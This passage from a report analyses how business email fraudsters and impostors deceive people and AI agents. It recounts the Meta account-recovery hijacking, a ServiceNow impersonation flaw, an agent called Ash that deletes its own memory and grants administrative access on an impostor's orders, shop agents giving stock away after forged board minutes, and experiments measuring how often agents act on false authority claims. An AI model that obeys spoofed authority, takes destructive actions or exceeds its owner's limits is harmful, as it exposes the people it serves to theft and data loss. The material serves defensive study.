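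AFP's categories also overlap. Some describe a method and others an identity, so a spoofed email from a supposed vendor can count under both. According to Nacha's *Business Email Compromise Attempts Rose Sharply in 2025, Report Finds* (2026), 85 percent reported spoofed emails. In the previous year's survey, 45 percent cited vendor impostors, up 11 percentage points from the year before, according to Georgia CEO's *Survey* (2025). The surveys still show that supplier impersonation is common in the United States too. Only 7 percent of organisations that experienced fraud in 2025 named an attempted deepfake (an AI-generated imitation of a person's voice or image) as a source.

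Truist, the bank that sponsored the AFP survey, sells fraud protection and advertises it at the end of the published highlights, although AFP says it alone was responsible for the questions and conclusions. UK Finance published its report in partnership with two sellers of fraud-detection technology, and argues in it that technology and telecoms firms should bear more of the cost of fraud. These interests are a reason to treat both bodies' explanations for a trend more cautiously than their case counts.

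### How Fideuram's chairman came to order the transfers

Loss totals can't show how a false order gets past experienced people. One case from February 2026 does so in unusual detail. Impostors obtained about €95 million from Fideuram, the private-banking arm of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) relies on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and both banks declined to comment. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) follows a reconstruction by the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*. By these accounts, the fraud ran as follows:

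1. Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the chief executive of Intesa, the parent company. It asked for urgent transfers for an international deal and alluded to technical problems that kept Intesa from acting directly.
2. A caller who sounded like a senior partner at a large law firm confirmed the request. The chairman knew the partner personally. The impostors had cloned his voice.
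3. Emails that appeared to come from the law firm supplied details of the companies and accounts that were to receive the money.
4. The chairman told Fideuram's finance director to make the transfers, mostly to accounts in China and Hong Kong.

Il Post notes that nearly €100 million is a normal sum for such a deal and well within the means of a bank that manages €450 billion. The message explained why the parent company needed its subsidiary to pay, which was the oddest part of the request.

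The impostors chose all three channels through which the chairman received confirmation. Out-of-band verification would have required someone at Fideuram to contact Intesa's chief executive through a number or account that the bank already had. Neither Reuters nor Il Post mentions anyone doing so. Il Post recalls a 2024 case in Hong Kong in which an employee was suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction until a deepfake of the finance chief approved it in a video conference. That fraud cost $25 million. A second channel supplied by the criminal can do harm because it removes a doubt that might have stopped the payment.

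The finance director's position is closer to that of an AI agent. His order came from the real chairman, who had the authority to give it and would have confirmed it if the director had phoned him on a known number. The false authority lay one step earlier, in the claim that the parent company wanted the money moved. An agent that confirms every order with the distributor's real finance chief is likewise still exposed if an impostor has deceived the finance chief, so someone has to check the claim on which the order rests.

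Fideuram noticed irregularities soon after the transfers and alerted banks and authorities abroad. A bank in China immediately returned €40 million, and more came back from a bank in Portugal. Reuters' sources put the total recovered at about €53 million and the amount still missing at about €36 million, which leaves about €6 million of the original sum unexplained. The missing money had passed through a chain of accounts and into cryptocurrency. Milan prosecutors are investigating a foreign national on suspicion of computer fraud. The chairman, who resigned in March citing personal reasons, is not under investigation.

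### Evidence that controls reduce losses

AFP asked organisations which measures they used against BEC and how effective they judged each to be. Ninety-four percent said they verified transfer requests by phoning an authorized contact at the payee, using a number from their own records. Of the ratings for this measure, 63 percent were "very effective", the highest share for any measure on the list, and none was negative. These ratings are encouraging, but they are opinions, and too few organisations go without the control to allow a comparison. Having a policy of calling also doesn't mean that staff call every time.

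One respondent's story shows that a call to confirm new bank details is useless if the phone number comes from the same email as the details. Someone posing as a client emailed new bank details, and the accounts-payable staff called the number in the email to confirm them. A system error prevented the new details from being saved correctly, so the first payment went to the real client. The fraudster demanded payment again, and the company sent a wire, which bounced because the fraudulent account could not accept wires. The company avoided a loss only because of these two accidents.

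Ninety-four percent of organisations also required senior management to sign off transactions above a threshold, and 52 percent of the ratings for this measure were "very effective". The value of a second approver depends on whether that person looks at different evidence. If each of two approvers misses one false request in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss one in a hundred. If the second simply trusts the first, the pair still misses one in ten. Another AFP respondent described a criminal who took over a key vendor's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which the company processed "in the normal way with all approval steps". Every approver saw an invoice from a genuine address. The criminal had also asked for a change of bank account, and the new details went into the system before the treasury department could confirm them.

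**Payee-name checks.** When a customer enters a payment, the sending bank can ask the receiving bank whether the name matches the account number, and warn the customer if it does not. Britain's largest banks introduced this check, called Confirmation of Payee, in 2020. UK Finance has no comparable figures from before that year, so a true before-and-after comparison isn't possible, but the later trend is suggestive:

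| United Kingdom | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice and mandate losses | £68.8m | £56.7m | £49.5m | £50.3m | £43.1m | £41.3m |
| Invoice and mandate cases | 4,721 | 4,330 | 3,340 | 3,110 | 2,361 | 2,305 |
| CEO fraud losses | £4.8m | £12.7m | £13.4m | £11.6m | £11.9m | £5.6m |
| CEO fraud cases | 357 | 461 | 432 | 411 | 277 | 197 |

Invoice losses fell by 40 percent between 2020 and 2025. Over the same years, losses from frauds in which the victim pays the intended payee, who turns out to be a cheat, more than doubled, from about £200 million to £437 million. A name check cannot stop these frauds because the payee's name is correct. This contrast is what one would expect if the check worked, and UK Finance says that the check and on-screen warnings may help catch redirected payments. But the warnings also changed, banks ran education campaigns,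 and criminals may have moved to investment scams simply because social media made victims easier to find.

Name checks should be less effective against CEO fraud than against invoice fraud, because the impostor can supply the true name of the shell company that owns the new account. This seems to fit the losses from CEO fraud, which stayed above £11 million from 2021 to 2024 while invoice losses fell. But the number of CEO fraud cases fell by 45 percent between 2020 and 2025, nearly as much as invoice cases. With only a few hundred cases a year, a few large thefts can keep losses high. The British data are therefore compatible with a benefit from name checks but can't establish its size. Euro area banks have had to offer a similar check only since October 2025, which is too recent to show a trend.

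For the distributor, the check would probably catch the bank-detail change, because the supplier's name would not match the name on the impostor's account. It would probably pass the new-account payment if the impostor gave the account holder's real name, and it would certainly pass the goods payment. Because the check produces only a warning, the impostor could tell the agent in advance to expect a mismatch and ignore it, unless software turned the warning into a refusal.

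A receiving bank can freeze the account if it learns of a fraud before the money moves on. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes how the bureau's recovery team sends the transaction details to a named contact at the bank and asks for a freeze. In 2025 the team acted on 3,900 incidents in which criminals had tried to take $1.164 billion, and banks froze $679 million (58 percent) of it.

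That rate is too high for BEC as a whole, because it covers other frauds and the team acts only where a case meets its criteria. Even if every frozen dollar had come from BEC, the total would equal only 22 percent of the BEC losses reported that year, and frozen money still has to be returned to its owner. In the British figures, businesses got back 23 percent of CEO fraud losses and 38 percent of invoice losses, including refunds by the victim's own bank. Britain's compulsory reimbursement rules, in force since October 2024, cover individuals, charities and very small businesses, so larger companies depend much more on luck and speed. AFP found that, among organisations that experienced payments fraud of any kind, 30 percent recovered more than three-quarters of the lost funds and 20 percent recovered nothing.

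Freezing an account in one case can help a bank recall a wire in another. In March 2025 the FBI's team froze an account that had received the Missouri home buyer's money. Its owner was another fraud victim, whom the criminals had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The next month a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. Luckily for the city, the criminals had reused an account the receiving bank already knew about, so that bank contacted the city's bank, which recalled the wire.

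Recalling a payment depends on somebody noticing the fraud, and automation could delay that. In AFP's survey, treasury staff discovered fraud most often, because they watched the company's bank accounts. If the distributor's agent both makes the payments and reconciles them with the bank statement, it may match the fraudulent payment to the fraudulent instruction and report no discrepancy. The unpaid supplier might then be the first to notice, some weeks later.

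### A formula for expected loss

A company can combine these quantities into an estimate of its annual loss from one kind of false request:

expected loss = N × a × c × L × u

- N is the number of attempts that reach the agent in a year.
- a is the chance that the agent acts on an attempt.
- c is the chance that the other controls let the action through, given that the agent has acted.
- L is the amount lost when they do.
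- u is the share that the company does not recover.

In the calculation for the distributor, the impostors make 20 attempts a year of each kind, and the agent acts on 10 percent of them. Both numbers are invented for the example. The amounts for the new-account and goods payments come from the impostor's emails, and the supplier's next invoice after the bank-detail change is assumed to be $30,000. The unrecovered shares for the first two rows come from British business accounts and may not suit an American company. The distributor recovers nothing on the goods payment, because the supplier has earned the money and the goods are gone. In the last column, a person must confirm any new or changed account by calling a known number, which is assumed to stop 90 percent of the false requests.

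| Request | L | u | Expected loss, no call-back (c = 1) | Expected loss with call-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New-account payment | $48,000 | 0.77 | $73,900 | $7,400 |
| Bank-detail change | $30,000 | 0.62 | $37,200 | $3,700 |
| Goods payment | $9,000 | 1.00 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Total | | | $129,100 | $29,100 |

The call-back cuts the total by more than three-quarters. The goods payment, which had seemed the smallest of the three problems, then makes up 62 percent of what remains. It involves no new account, so nothing triggers the call. Calling the supplier wouldn't help anyway, because the supplier did receive an order and wants to be paid. The table's figures also depend on the impostors making the same mix of attempts as before. If the call-back defeated most of their requests involving new accounts, they would have a reason to order more goods.

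The impostor also partly chooses the amount. Without a call-back, a request for the agent's full $250,000 limit would raise the first row to $385,000. A request that large might arouse more suspicion, so a could fall as L rises. If large and small requests succeed at different rates, a company should calculate the losses from each separately and add them, rather than multiply an average success rate by an average amount.

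Past losses cannot supply the missing values, because they reflect several factors multiplied together. If each of the FBI's 24,768 complaints represented one successful fraud, they could have come from about 250,000 attempts at a 10 percent success rate or 2.5 million at 1 percent. AFP directly estimates that 20 of every 100 fraud attempts succeed. But its published highlights don't explain the calculation, the figure covers forged checks and stolen cards as well as email, and respondents can only count attempts that somebody noticed.

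Attack success rates from laboratory tests of AI agents are a poor substitute for loss data, partly because they depend on which attacks the testers choose. These rates measure the share of trials in which the agent did, or attempted, what the attacker wanted. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, changing the wording around one command raised its success rate from 2 to 70 percent. An average over all the wordings applies only to an attacker who picks them at random. A real impostor who found one that worked would keep using it, and could use it on every company with the same agent.

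Repetition matters even when the rate is low. If an agent obeys 2 percent of false orders and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

Human staff also receive repeated attempts, but a clerk who has just caught one fraud is likely to be more careful with the next email. An agent that keeps no memory between runs handles each attempt as if it were the first.

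Laboratory rates can also give the wrong value for c. If the test included a filter or an approval step, its result corresponds to a × c, and multiplying by c again counts the same protection twice. If it included neither, the company still needs to know how often its controls would stop the requests that deceived the agent. Those requests are likely to be more persuasive than average, so approvers may miss more of them than they would in an ordinary sample. At Fideuram, the chairman was convinced first, and the finance director then received the request as the chairman's own order.

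A company could get better values by sending its own agent harmless test requests that imitate the fraud attempts in its mail, with the usual approvers in place and unaware of the test. This would measure a and c together under the agent's normal working conditions. The company would still have to guess N, because it knows only about the attempts that someone caught.

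## Incidents and field trials in which agents obeyed impostors

The evidence that AI agents obey impostors comes from individual cases, not fraud statistics. The best documented are an attack on Instagram accounts, a flaw that a security firm found in ServiceNow's workplace software, a laboratory study of agents with email and chat accounts, and two trials of an AI shopkeeper. The impostors posed as account holders, an administrator, an agent's owner or a board of directors.

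### Meta's account recovery assistant

In March 2026 Meta launched an AI support assistant worldwide on Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2026) said the assistant could reset passwords for Facebook users, with Instagram to follow, and that it was starting to offer the assistant to people who could not log in. Meta's product page, *Customer support*, also lists help with regaining access to an account. To provide that help, the assistant has to let someone into an account without the usual proof that the account is theirs.

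Hackers used this power on other people's accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video of the method that pro-Iranian hackers posted on Telegram:

1. The hacker connected through a server near the account holder's usual location and asked for a password reset.
2. The hacker then chose to chat with the assistant and told it to link the account to a new email address.
3. The assistant sent a one-time code to the new address.
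4. The hacker used the code to set a new password.

404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* describes a video in which the hacker gave only the target's username and the new email address. The code proved only that the hacker could read mail at that address. The accounts-payable staff who confirmed new bank details by phoning the number in a fraudster's email made the same mistake of checking a request through contact details that the requester had supplied.

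The hackers posted political messages from the Obama White House's dormant account and a senior Space Force official's account. About 34,000 accounts were affected, according to internal Meta documents cited in Isaac and Tan (2026), *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*. The hackers got into 20,000 of these and took over more than 3,500 usernames, some of which they could resell. Meta's filing with Maine's attorney general gives a figure of 20,225 people and dates the first hacks to about April 17, according to This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*.

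The two totals are compatible if the filing counts only the accounts that hackers entered. Isaac and Tan do not explain what happened to the other 14,000. Two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to the owner's phone, may have kept the hackers out of some of them. Even the lower total may be too high, since SecurityWeek notes that it could include people who had reset their own passwords.

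Meta blamed a bug outside the assistant. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the company wrote that the tool "functioned as intended" but that a separate code path failed to check whether the email address supplied matched the one on the account. As a result, the system sent reset links to addresses it should have rejected.

Outside experts disagreed about what kind of failure this was. In Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, some called it prompt injection, while Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift blamed Meta for giving the model privileged actions without matching access controls. In *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, a short comment on 404 Media's story, Willison (2026) thought the breach hardly qualified as prompt injection.

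The evidence favours a missing authorization check as the cause. The hackers typed their request into the chat where users are supposed to make requests, so the model did not treat data as an instruction. Comparing two email addresses would have stopped them however the model interpreted the request. Quarkslab's medical assistant had the same fault, in a tool that never checked whose record it was fetching. But Meta's defence of the tool is weaker than it sounds, because Meta had given an assistant that strangers could talk to the power to reset passwords and relied entirely on the check that failed to keep this safe.

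With this repair, someone who has lost access to their old email address will also fail the comparison. Account recovery exists partly to help these people, and they will need another way to prove ownership.

Meta discovered the attack on May 31, about six weeks after it began. The same day it disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links. It also made the affected users log in again through verified channels, and promised to fix the email comparison before relaunching the tool. Isaac and Tan quote an internal decision to pause one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords, and leave every other product running. Meta had a reason to keep its automated support agents, which it credits with a 30 percent rise in the number of American and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts.

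### An email address as proof of identity

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use for support tickets, equipment orders and other internal business. In October 2025 Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni found that an outsider could pose as any employee of a customer and give orders to that customer's ServiceNow agents. The two companies made the flaw public in January 2026.

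The flaw was in how ServiceNow identified people who messaged its agents from other programs. The outside program had to present a secret, and ServiceNow then matched the sender to an employee by email address alone. But ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer, so anyone who had it and knew an administrator's email address could act as that administrator.

AppOmni considered this impersonation a fairly small danger by itself, because an impostor could message human support staff under a false name but could not read the reply. The agents made it much more serious. ServiceNow supplied customers with an example agent that could create records in any database table, and Costello got it to create a user account and make that account an administrator.

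The agent asked for confirmation before each of these steps, but it asked in the same conversation, and ServiceNow accepted the answer based on the same false identity. Costello sent a go-ahead without needing to see the question. This kind of confirmation step can catch an honest user's mistake, but an impostor who has already passed as the user can also give the confirmation.

The identity was already false when the message reached the agent, so no language model had to be fooled. The agent's actions also depended on the permissions of the employee it was supposedly serving, much as the shared-rights rule requires. But that employee appeared to be an administrator, so the rule blocked almost no actions.

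There is no sign that criminals used the flaw. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that on October 30, a week after AppOmni reported the problem, ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts, and that the company had no evidence of earlier attacks. MITRE's vulnerability record, *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform*, lists exploitation as "none". It classes the flaw as execution with unnecessary privileges, which emphasizes the agent's excessive power, whereas AppOmni's account begins with the failure to identify the sender. ServiceNow addressed both problems by replacing the secret and removing the example agent.

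AppOmni warns that customers can recreate the problem in agents they build themselves. It advises them to require a second factor when linking an outside identity to an employee, review new agents before use, and switch off idle ones. The company has an interest in the warning because it sells a product that protects ServiceNow agents, but the advice follows from how the attack worked.

AppOmni demonstrated another attack on the same platform. According to CyberScoop, an employee with few permissions could plant instructions in a data field, and a more senior colleague's agent would later read and follow them. That agent could also recruit more powerful agents. Better identification would not have stopped the attack, because the senior colleague really had started the agent. ServiceNow replied that its agents were behaving as designed, and it clarified its documentation.

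### A familiar name in a new channel

In the laboratory study, the model itself misjudged identity. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents lasting memory and accounts for email and the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command on their own virtual machines and edit any of their own files, including their operating instructions. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave.

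One agent, called Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another researcher kept asking Ash for sensitive information about other people until Ash refused to deal with that researcher further and referred them to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused because each Discord account has a permanent ID number, and the researcher's had not changed.

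The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there, or its warnings about this person. It concluded from the display name and the tone of the messages that it was talking to its owner. On the impostor's orders, it began to shut itself down, deleted its memory and configuration files, and gave the impostor administrative access.

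Ash had used an ID number to expose an impostor in the first channel, but nothing required it to check the number before deleting files. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID number into the agent's standing instructions so that it applies in every channel. This would help, but Ash could edit those instructions, so an impostor who succeeded once could have the number replaced. It would be safer to keep the number in software that the agent cannot change, and to have that software block deletions ordered by anyone other than the owner.

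Shapira later used the same false name to tell Ash about an invented emergency involving a dangerous man. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list, causing a kind of harm that restoring deleted files would not repair. Several recipients wrote to Shapira within minutes.

The agents also resisted many attempts. One ignored more than 14 variations of text formatted to look like system commands. In another test, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Neither agent believed the email. They then messaged Andy's Discord account to ask whether he was still the one using it, and accepted the answer. Andy did still control the account, but a hijacker would have given the same reply.

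Doug reasoned better about the other proofs of identity that the researcher offered. It rejected them, saying that accepting them would mean "letting you define what counts as proof". Out-of-band verification rests on the same principle. Doug had no independent channel, however, so an owner who really had lost both accounts could not have regained control through the agent.

### Forged board papers and a second agent

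Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by an agent called Claudius, a version of the Claude model. Claudius found products, set prices and dealt with customers, but a person had to approve purchases. After the shop lost money in the first phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive.

Before the new agent took up the post, Claudius held a staff vote on its name. One employee claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. Someone then suggested that the name should include Mihir's, and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. The operators had to take the position back. Claudius had no list of votes to check the claim against, and it also confused choosing the agent's name with choosing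 the chief executive.

A trial at the *Wall Street Journal* in late 2025 came closer to spoofed executive authority. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) reports that nearly 70 journalists could message the first version of Claudius. One invented a company rule and told Claudius to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. It also gave away a lot of stock, including a PlayStation that the newsroom later returned, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

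The second version of Claudius used a newer model, worked under Seymour Cash and could place orders of up to $80 without human approval. Katherine Long, a reporter, gave it a forged document describing the shop as a company whose purpose included fun for the newsroom. She also gave it fake board minutes in which the directors suspended Seymour's approval powers and stopped all for-profit sales.

At first, Claudius told Seymour that the minutes looked fabricated, and Seymour told Claudius to accept nothing until a board member had confirmed them. But after further discussion with Claudius, Seymour accepted the board's decision, and everything in the shop became free. The $80 limit did not prevent the losses because it applied to buying stock, not to giving it away.

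Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals as messages filled its context window, the text that a model can take into account at once. Anthropic also said that the model in the trial had fewer guardrails than the models it offers to customers. Whatever the cause, better detection would not have been enough, because the agents had detected the forgery. The operators could have kept the first refusal in force by allowing changes to Seymour's powers only through a settings page that neither agent could edit, so that the minutes would have had no effect.

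Seymour added little as a check on Claudius. Anthropic says Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. In Anthropic's offices, Seymour refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after Seymour arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these also gave up all the revenue. Claudius also told Seymour about the forged minutes, so the two agents' mistakes were unlikely to be independent.

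Two agents running the same model do not always agree, though. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher separately asked Doug and Mira, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later compared notes, Doug warned that the requests looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira decided to refuse such requests in future. Doug was useful because it had dealt with the researcher separately, but its warning came after Mira had moved the file. A company that wants a second agent as a check would need it to judge the original request before the first agent acts, without relying on the first agent's account.

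### The missing checks applied to the distributor

The distributor could add versions of these missing checks to its accounts-payable agent. The table is based on the assumption that the agent acts on the three requests only because it believes the finance chief sent them.

| Check | Impostor writes from a lookalike address | Impostor writes from the finance chief's real mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Software compares the sender's full address with the finance chief's | Stops all three requests | Stops none |
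| Finance chief must confirm each order with a second factor kept outside the mailbox | Stops all three | Stops all three |
| Supplier must confirm new bank details through contacts already on file | Stops the bank-detail change | Stops the bank-detail change |

The second factor gives the widest protection, though the finance chief may still approve the goods payment by mistake when the supplier's genuine invoice arrives. The *Journal*'s trial also suggests that the distributor should not let any message to the agent switch these checks off, because an impostor could start by claiming that the board has suspended them.

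### Payments to false executives

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an AI agent paying an impostor who posed as an executive. The closest cases are in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated summary of research by the security firm Zscaler. It describes two prompt injection campaigns in which hidden text on malicious websites led agents to make unauthorized payments. Neither campaign involved an executive.

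Criminals already send emails that would test whether an agent obeys impostors. Microsoft (2026) observed a campaign of more than a million emails in which a fraudster posed as the chief executives of many companies and asked their accounts-payable departments for nearly $50,000. The fraudster backed up the request with a fake email thread and invoice. An agent connected to a company's accounts-payable mailbox will read emails like these even if the sender doesn't know it exists.

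The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that agents refuse such requests. Perhaps few agents can yet pay new accounts without a person's approval. A company that lost money this way would also have little reason to announce it, and might record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud.

### Why the cases give no success rate

A single success proves that an attack is possible. Ash caught an impostor once, then obeyed the same one and deleted files, so catching an impostor once does not guarantee that an agent will do so again. A detailed account of an attack also shows where a check would have worked.

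Neither the trial by Shapira and colleagues nor the *Journal*'s was meant to measure how often agents obey impostors, which would also require knowing how often they refuse. Shapira and colleagues report that several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded, and that the team did not record every failed attempt. The *Journal*'s reporters had weeks to experiment, and one of them exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius before it agreed to give everything away for a couple of hours.

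The large number of Instagram victims doesn't show how often agents obey impostors either. The hackers exploited one fault thousands of times, and Meta has not said how many attempts failed. The total depended on how many hackers knew the method, how many accounts lacked two-factor login, and how long Meta took to notice. A company with a working email check could have run a similar assistant for the same six weeks and lost no accounts this way.

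Attacks are also more likely to come to light when the attackers publicize them. The Instagram attack became widely known after hackers defaced famous accounts and posted their method on Telegram. Someone who tricked a payment agent would have good reason to keep quiet and reuse the method. To estimate how often attacks succeed, researchers have to choose the attacks in advance and count every attempt, including failures.

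## Experiments on whether models can tell who is giving the order

Researchers have run many of these experiments since 2025. In most, they put a false claim of identity or permission into something an agent reads, such as an email or a stored note, and count how often the agent acts on it. The success rates range from below 1 percent to above 95 percent. Much of that spread comes from how the researchers define success and whether the attacker may revise a failed attack.

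### One clause in an email

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of emails to an office assistant. The emails in each pair differ in only one clause. In one version the clause claims authority, for example by saying that company policy has already authorized the assistant to send acknowledgements, and in the neutral version it doesn't. The user has asked the assistant either to reply or only to summarize the mail, in which case it should send nothing. The table shows how often the assistant sent an email.

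| Model | Summary only, neutral | Summary only, authority claim | Reply requested, neutral | Reply requested, authority claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

When the user had asked only for a summary, the claim of authority raised the reply rate by three or four percentage points. The larger failure is that LLaMA, an open model from Meta, also replied to about half of the neutral emails. Some of these said that an automated reply would be fine, so the small gap measures the effect of claiming authority when an email already invites a reply. The effect might be larger when it does not. An acknowledgement is also much less serious than a payment, and the assistant's instructions let it act on requests that matched a verifiable company policy.

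SecAlign, a version of LLaMA with extra training to resist prompt injection, sent more unwanted replies than the original. Neither model sent anything when tested on a separate set of 4,300 injections written by people, so resisting recognisable injections did not protect them against ordinary-looking mail.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also ran two of Meta's injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on all 8,400 emails. They measured the detectors by AUROC, which is the chance that a detector finds a randomly chosen email with an authority claim more suspicious than a randomly chosen neutral one:

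AUROC = P(score of authority email > score of neutral email)

A perfect detector would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5. The two detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59, so the first rated the neutral emails as slightly more suspicious. Neither kind of email contained the phrases these detectors are trained to find, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions, so this test was outside their intended use. A new detector could presumably learn to spot claims of authority, but it couldn't determine which claims were true or what the user had allowed, because the email doesn't contain that information.

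### One set of trials, three success rates

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, put the false claim in an agent's stored memory. The agent managed files and had a deletion tool. One memory record contained an instruction to preserve a project directory, and a forged record, written as a notice from some authority, contained an instruction to clean up. Leong tried 50 wordings of the forged record on 29 models, which gave 14,294 valid trials. The first version of the paper reported a success rate of 1.21 percent, and the October 2026 revision gives three rates for the same trials.

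| What counts as a success | Mean across models |
|---|---|
| A command to delete the protected directory by name | 1.21% |
| A command that would delete it, including by deleting a folder that contains it | 12.9% |
| Any delete command | 20.2% |

The first rule counted most of the damaging commands as refusals. None of the 50 wordings named a directory, so the agents had to choose one, and they usually chose the parent folder. Deleting a parent folder normally deletes everything inside it. The second rule is closer to the harm a company would suffer, but Leong chose it after seeing the data. A rule fixed before data collection, as the first was, is normally more trustworthy. The deletion tool was simulated, so no files were lost. Without the forged record, the rate under the second rule was 0.08 percent.

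A test of payment agents could go wrong in the same way. If the testers counted only payments of exactly $48,000, an agent that sent the impostor $47,500 would pass.

The rates also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Under the second rule, 13 of the 29 models had rates above 5 percent, while eight never issued a damaging command. Leong chose the models for their availability, so the mean isn't an estimate of the rate among agents in use. Even if it were, a company would need the figure for its own model.

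In a related test, Gemini 3 Flash Preview obeyed none of the forged orders. But in one of the two message formats it also ignored all 50 properly authorized deletion requests, so its results in that format are not evidence that it could tell forged orders from authorized ones.

Telling a model to look for forgery before acting helped in most cases. Leong tried two wordings of this instruction on ten models, and seven never deleted anything with either. GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, deleted files in 6 of 150 trials with one wording and in all 150 with the other, which was longer and ended by telling it to proceed with the user's request. The instruction also caused false alarms, which would make a payment agent useless if it raised them for every invoice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 voiced suspicion about a harmless maintenance note in all 150 trials.

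### Rank, permission and plausible reasons

These results leave open whether a senior name matters or whether agents act on any plausible request. Leong compared the forged official record with a casual note from a colleague. The note gave no title, claimed no priority, and said that the directory held old scratch files. All ten models obeyed the casual note in at least 71 of 150 trials, and six of them obeyed it more often than they obeyed the forged record. The two Claude models never obeyed the forged record.

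The casual note gave a reason for the deletion, which may partly explain its success. Neither the agent's instructions nor its memory prohibited deletion in this test, so obeying a polite colleague was arguably correct.

The results were different when a rule prohibited the action. Leong told three models that they had read-only access, had the user request a deletion anyway, and varied only the memory record. A record falsely claiming temporary extra permissions led to a delete command in 53 of 150 trials. The models issued no delete commands when the record gave an equally long business reason for the deletion, when it forbade the deletion, or when there was no record. Of the 53 delete commands, 50 came from GPT-4.1-mini, three from GPT-5.1 and none from GPT-5.5. Leong also tried claims of five rising levels of authority on two resistant models, and none of the 300 attempts worked.

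*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gave teams of cooperating agents harmful tasks, each with a false statement that someone like an administrator had requested it. In the most vulnerable arrangement, the agents carried out 82 percent of these tasks on average across ten models, most of them now old. The paper attributes this to deference to perceived authority, but it did not test the same tasks without the false statement, so the agents might have carried out many of them anyway.

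In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested false senders in a more realistic office setting. They built five simulated workplaces, each with 50 to 60 files and a cast of named colleagues, and had an agent work through 64 turns of conversation with its user. Late in the conversation, the agent encountered an attack in an email, on a web page or in a skill file (standing procedures for the agent). The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the whole harmful action. They ran each case three times and recorded the majority outcome.

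Email attacks succeeded in 60.5 percent of cases on average, ranging from 45 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75 percent for GPT-5.1 when both used OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Wei and colleagues had rewritten the emails over several rounds until they worked against leading models, so the average reflects a skilled attacker's success rate. Many of the cases were data leaks. Across all three channels, attacks that replaced a genuine recipient, account number or other destination succeeded about 30 to 35 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 55 to 70 percent with the other models.

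In the simulated finance department, an attacker posing as the treasurer got the agent to disclose confidential data, but one posing as the chief financial officer (CFO) failed. Wei and colleagues conclude that agents give little weight to seniority and instead judge whether the named person would plausibly make the request. They describe a single case and give no success rate. They also note that the CFO's request was vague and that precise instructions work better, so the wording may explain part of the difference.

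A familiar name seems to matter more. In eight data-leak cases, Wei and colleagues left the malicious content unchanged but replaced coworkers' names in the workplace with job titles, so the agent could no longer match the sender's name to a coworker it knew from the files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then leaked 19 of 40 confidential items, down from all 40. If this holds for payments, the distributor's impostor might do better posing as the treasurer, or as whoever normally forwards the invoices, than as the finance chief. A filter that examined only messages from supposed executives would miss that email.

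Agents also sometimes obey people who exceed the authority they were given. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 scenarios in which a user authorized someone to give the agent certain kinds of orders, and that person then asked for something else. Three leading models carried out the unauthorized request in 30 to 36 percent of cases. The rates fell to between 7 and 25 percent when the agent had already handled permitted requests from the same person, presumably because those requests showed what the user had authorized.

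In another 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked the model to do a permitted internal task and send an unapproved message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65 percent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. When the user had explicitly said that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12 percent for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. Nobody in these scenarios lied about their identity, so checking identities would not have prevented any of the failures.

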